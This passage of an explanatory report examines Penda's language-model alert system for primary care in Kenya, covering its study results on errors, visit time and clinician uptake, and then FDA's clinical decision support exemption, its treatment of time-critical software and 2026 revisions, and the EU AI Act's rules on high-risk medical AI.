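In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a check that runs in the background, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

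- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees only a checkmark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the advice.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The advice pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

At first, Penda ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda added the green checkmark because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming.

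The alerts are short. One red alert, about a toddler with diarrhea, has about 70 words, and fewer than 30 of them explain the reason for it. The clinician had prescribed metronidazole, which treats certain parasites and bacteria, but no test had found a parasite. The clinician could confirm this from the stool test and canceled the prescription. Penda also chose a fast model over slower ones that reason at length, because late advice was no use, and the average reply took under three seconds. A hospital that wanted the step-by-step reasoning that did best with radiologists would have to accept slower, longer answers.

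### Errors and visit time in Kenya

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who didn't. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures imply diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% with it and 57% without.

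But the physicians rated what clinicians had written, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, and some of those errors may have been questions that clinicians asked but didn't record. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The alerts had little effect at first. In the early weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who saw the alerts and in a comparison group for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then made the software faster, had enthusiastic colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The alerts had included reasons from the start, so reasons alone weren't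 enough to make clinicians act, although some clinicians may have received the alerts too late.

Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. Over 20 visits, that would add more than an hour. The extra time was greatest in visits that triggered the tool many times, which suggests that clinicians spent it dealing with the advice.

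*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial with 103 of Penda's clinicians and more than 9,000 patients. This time the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have become quicker with the tool, or the two studies may have measured time differently. Reviewers again rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. Because failures were so rare, the trial could have missed a real benefit.

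The trial also shows how clinicians respond to advice they can't avoid seeing. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Those who followed it partly resemble the intensive care doctors who accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected another. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians who had examined the patient may sometimes have had good reasons that weren't recorded, but they often seem to have relied on the advice too little.

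Neither Kenyan study compared alerts with and without reasons, so the improvement in the records could have come from the warnings alone. Some warnings do seem to need a reason, because a red light beside a prescription, with no text, would leave the clinician guessing whether the problem was the drug, the dose or a missing test.

Showing advice only when the model detects a problem saves time, but clinicians get no warning when the model misses one. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final color with the physicians' ratings of the same visits.

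| Final color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common after a final red as after a final green, so the colors are informative. But the physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green checkmark contained an error, though they often disagreed about what counted as one. A hurried clinician could easily read the checkmark as approval, and it comes with no reason that might make her look again.

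## The US rule on software for time-critical decisions

In the US, software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations may be exempt from regulation as a medical device. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't extend this exemption to software for urgent decisions, because it thinks clinicians won't have time for the review.

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. Before then, FDA regulated high-risk but not low-risk decision support, and companies struggled to tell which kind they were making. In Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, called it a "common-sense notion" that software only supports a physician if she can double-check the basis for its recommendations.

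Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption counts as a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. FDA doesn't check the evidence for exempt software before it goes on sale, so patients depend more on the clinician to catch mistakes.

### The four criteria

FDA divides the exemption into four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous stream of readings.
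2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes the software behind heatmaps, head CT arrows and skin diagnoses, however good its explanations are. It can also exclude software that uses only numbers. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) classifies a single blood glucose result as medical information under the second criterion, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

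For the third criterion, FDA distinguishes between offering options and directing the clinician. A ranked list of treatments meets the criterion, but a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction doesn't.

The fourth legal criterion concerns independent review. FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it uses, and how the developer built and tested it. It also recommends showing them the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The guidance covers both the general information on Duke's Model Facts sheet and the reasons for a particular recommendation. It isn't binding, so developers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

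### Why FDA treats urgent decisions differently

The version now in force dates from January 29, 2026. According to FDA, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her.

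The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that FDA cites only one paper for this argument, a 2004 aeronautics paper. Newer experiments provide some support. Time pressure increased over-reliance in the second alien experiment, and in another it moved pathologists' estimates slightly closer to the AI's.

But people making urgent decisions can also ignore good advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it had detected more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster. In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers without them.

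The alerts came without explanations, which may be one reason dispatchers seemed to neglect them. Hildt also suggests poor training and frequent false alarms as possible reasons, but no study has investigated them. The trial is a good reason to test software for urgent decisions with the people who will use it, because accurate alerts alone didn't improve the dispatchers' decisions.

### What changed in 2026

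Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. Despite its title, Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces the 2022 text. On January 6, 2026, FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion and removed most references to urgency from the third. The January 29 version corrected leftover wording.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
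| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth; some examples still cite both |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | FDA won't enforce device rules in some cases |
| Explaining the method | Summarize the logic or methods | Summarize the general approach in suitable detail and avoid information overload |

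The revision made little practical difference to software for urgent decisions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA's overall approach hasn't changed and that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

FDA's examples give only a rough idea of which software it will regulate. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a regulated device, but FDA doesn't intend to regulate some software that predicts such events without that time frame, or a tool that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that developers can't tell how long the time frame must be for FDA not to regulate the software. Software that predicts an event in the next week, for instance,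 might or might not be regulated.

The time frame of a prediction is also a poor measure of how long a clinician has to review it. The Australian prototype gave up to eight hours' warning, so a doctor could spend ten minutes checking an alert and still act early. But a doctor with four other patients waiting might not have even one minute to check it.

### An alarm and a treatment list

Suppose software reads an emergency patient's heart rate and oxygen level every hour. It sounds an alarm if the patient is likely to deteriorate within the next hour, and a SHAP chart shows which readings raised the predicted risk.

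A second program helps a doctor choose a drug for high blood pressure at a routine appointment. It lists three drugs in the order a guideline recommends, shows which of the guideline's conditions the patient meets, and warns that the record contains no recent kidney test.

| Criterion | Deterioration alarm | Blood-pressure list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails, because hourly readings form a pattern | Passes, because it uses readings from separate visits |
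| 2. Medical information | Fails, because FDA treats the pattern as a different kind of data | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations | Fails, because it gives a specific warning that calls for action | Passes, because it offers options |
| 4. Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Passes if it shows enough of the basis |

The alarm is almost identical to one of FDA's examples of a regulated device. The developer could meet the first two criteria by using only occasional test results, but the alarm would still be a device. FDA reaches the same conclusion about an alarm that detects sepsis or stroke from ordinary medical information. A clearer SHAP chart wouldn't change the alarm's status, because the decision would be just as urgent.

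Whether the blood-pressure list is exempt depends on what the software shows the doctor. The FDA would exempt a similar kidney-failure list that shows how the patient matches the guidelines and flags missing data. But it would regulate software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, even though that decision isn't urgent either. The depression software doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the drugs' warnings.

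### Can the doctor really review the basis?

A doctor can check the blood-pressure list against a guideline she knows or can look up. If a black-box model had ranked the drugs instead, she would have much less to check the ranking against.

The FDA includes AI among the methods a developer might describe. A summary of the training data and test results could help the doctor judge whether the model works for patients like hers, but not whether this ranking is right.

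Showing the factors behind the ranking would only partly solve this. The FDA would regulate one tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram partly because it doesn't show the key variables behind its suggestions. A SHAP chart could show those variables, and the doctor could check that the patient's age and test results were correct, but she still couldn't tell whether the model had weighted them correctly. To review the suggestion independently, she needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a guideline or her own examination.

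Even when clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, they may not do so. Most of the neurosurgeons seldom wanted to check the heatmap, and intensive care doctors didn't look more at the chart or the monitor when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The legal condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a developer could meet it even if few clinicians ever read that basis. FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't specify what they should measure. A useful test would compare how often clinicians reject wrong recommendations when they are shown the basis and when they are not.

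In its examples of exempt software, FDA also assumes that clinicians have enough time and training for the review. But even when a decision isn't urgent, a clinician may have to make it during a short appointment. A 5,000-word study report would take about 21 minutes to read at a typical speed, nearly twice as long as the median consultation in the later Kenyan trial. A hospital committee could use such a report to choose software, but a doctor probably wouldn't open it during an appointment. FDA's new advice to put the most important information first is therefore an improvement.

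Some urgent recommendations, however, are quick to check, such as SHAKED's alert that mentioned a recent dental procedure. The FDA's rule would fit the evidence better if it considered both how urgent the decision is and how long a recommendation's basis takes to check, but regulators would find that harder to apply.

### Does the rule discourage useful tools?

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that FDA had added conditions that weren't in the law and that these hindered the development of useful software. According to Covington, the critics included the chairman of the Senate's health committee. Cooley adds that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work, so a broad exclusion could affect many tools that might help them.

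The text of the exemption, published on govinfo, doesn't mention urgency, but a later paragraph lets the health secretary withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. To do so, the secretary must consider whether clinicians have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's recommendations, publish the evidence, and allow at least 30 days for comment.

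Both sides can cite this paragraph. It shows that Congress clearly cared whether clinicians would have a real chance to review a recommendation. But critics could argue that Congress created a formal process for such cases, and that FDA has instead used nonbinding guidance to exclude urgent software from the exemption. FDA's best reply is that software can't enable independent review if clinicians have no time for one, so urgent software never qualified for the exemption.

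Regulation can also harm patients if a developer abandons a good sepsis alert because approval would be too slow or expensive. None of these critics shows how often that happens. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to helpful tools and discourage investment, but it addresses a separate FDA proposal.

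Gonzalez and Newberger worry about the opposite risk. They question whether the 2026 revision put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

On balance, FDA has a good reason to treat software for urgent decisions more strictly. If clinicians can't check a recommendation, someone should test the software before they use it. This is also the main argument for relying on validation instead of explanations. The weaker part of the rule covers non-urgent decisions, where a developer can avoid FDA review by providing information that clinicians may never read.

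The rule may also be a poor fit for software that hospitals build themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. These models would still be regulated, but differently from commercial devices. The framework could cover tools like Duke's Sepsis Watch.

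The FDA may soon address language models more directly. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

### The EU's approach

Under the EU AI Act, explaining a recommendation doesn't exempt software from regulation, whether or not the decision is urgent. Developers of high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices, will have to make its output clear enough for users to interpret and design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing these duties took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone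 high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act also gives patients, but not clinicians, a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers emergency triage systems but not most other medical AI. It seems to start on the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says is unchanged. But it may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.
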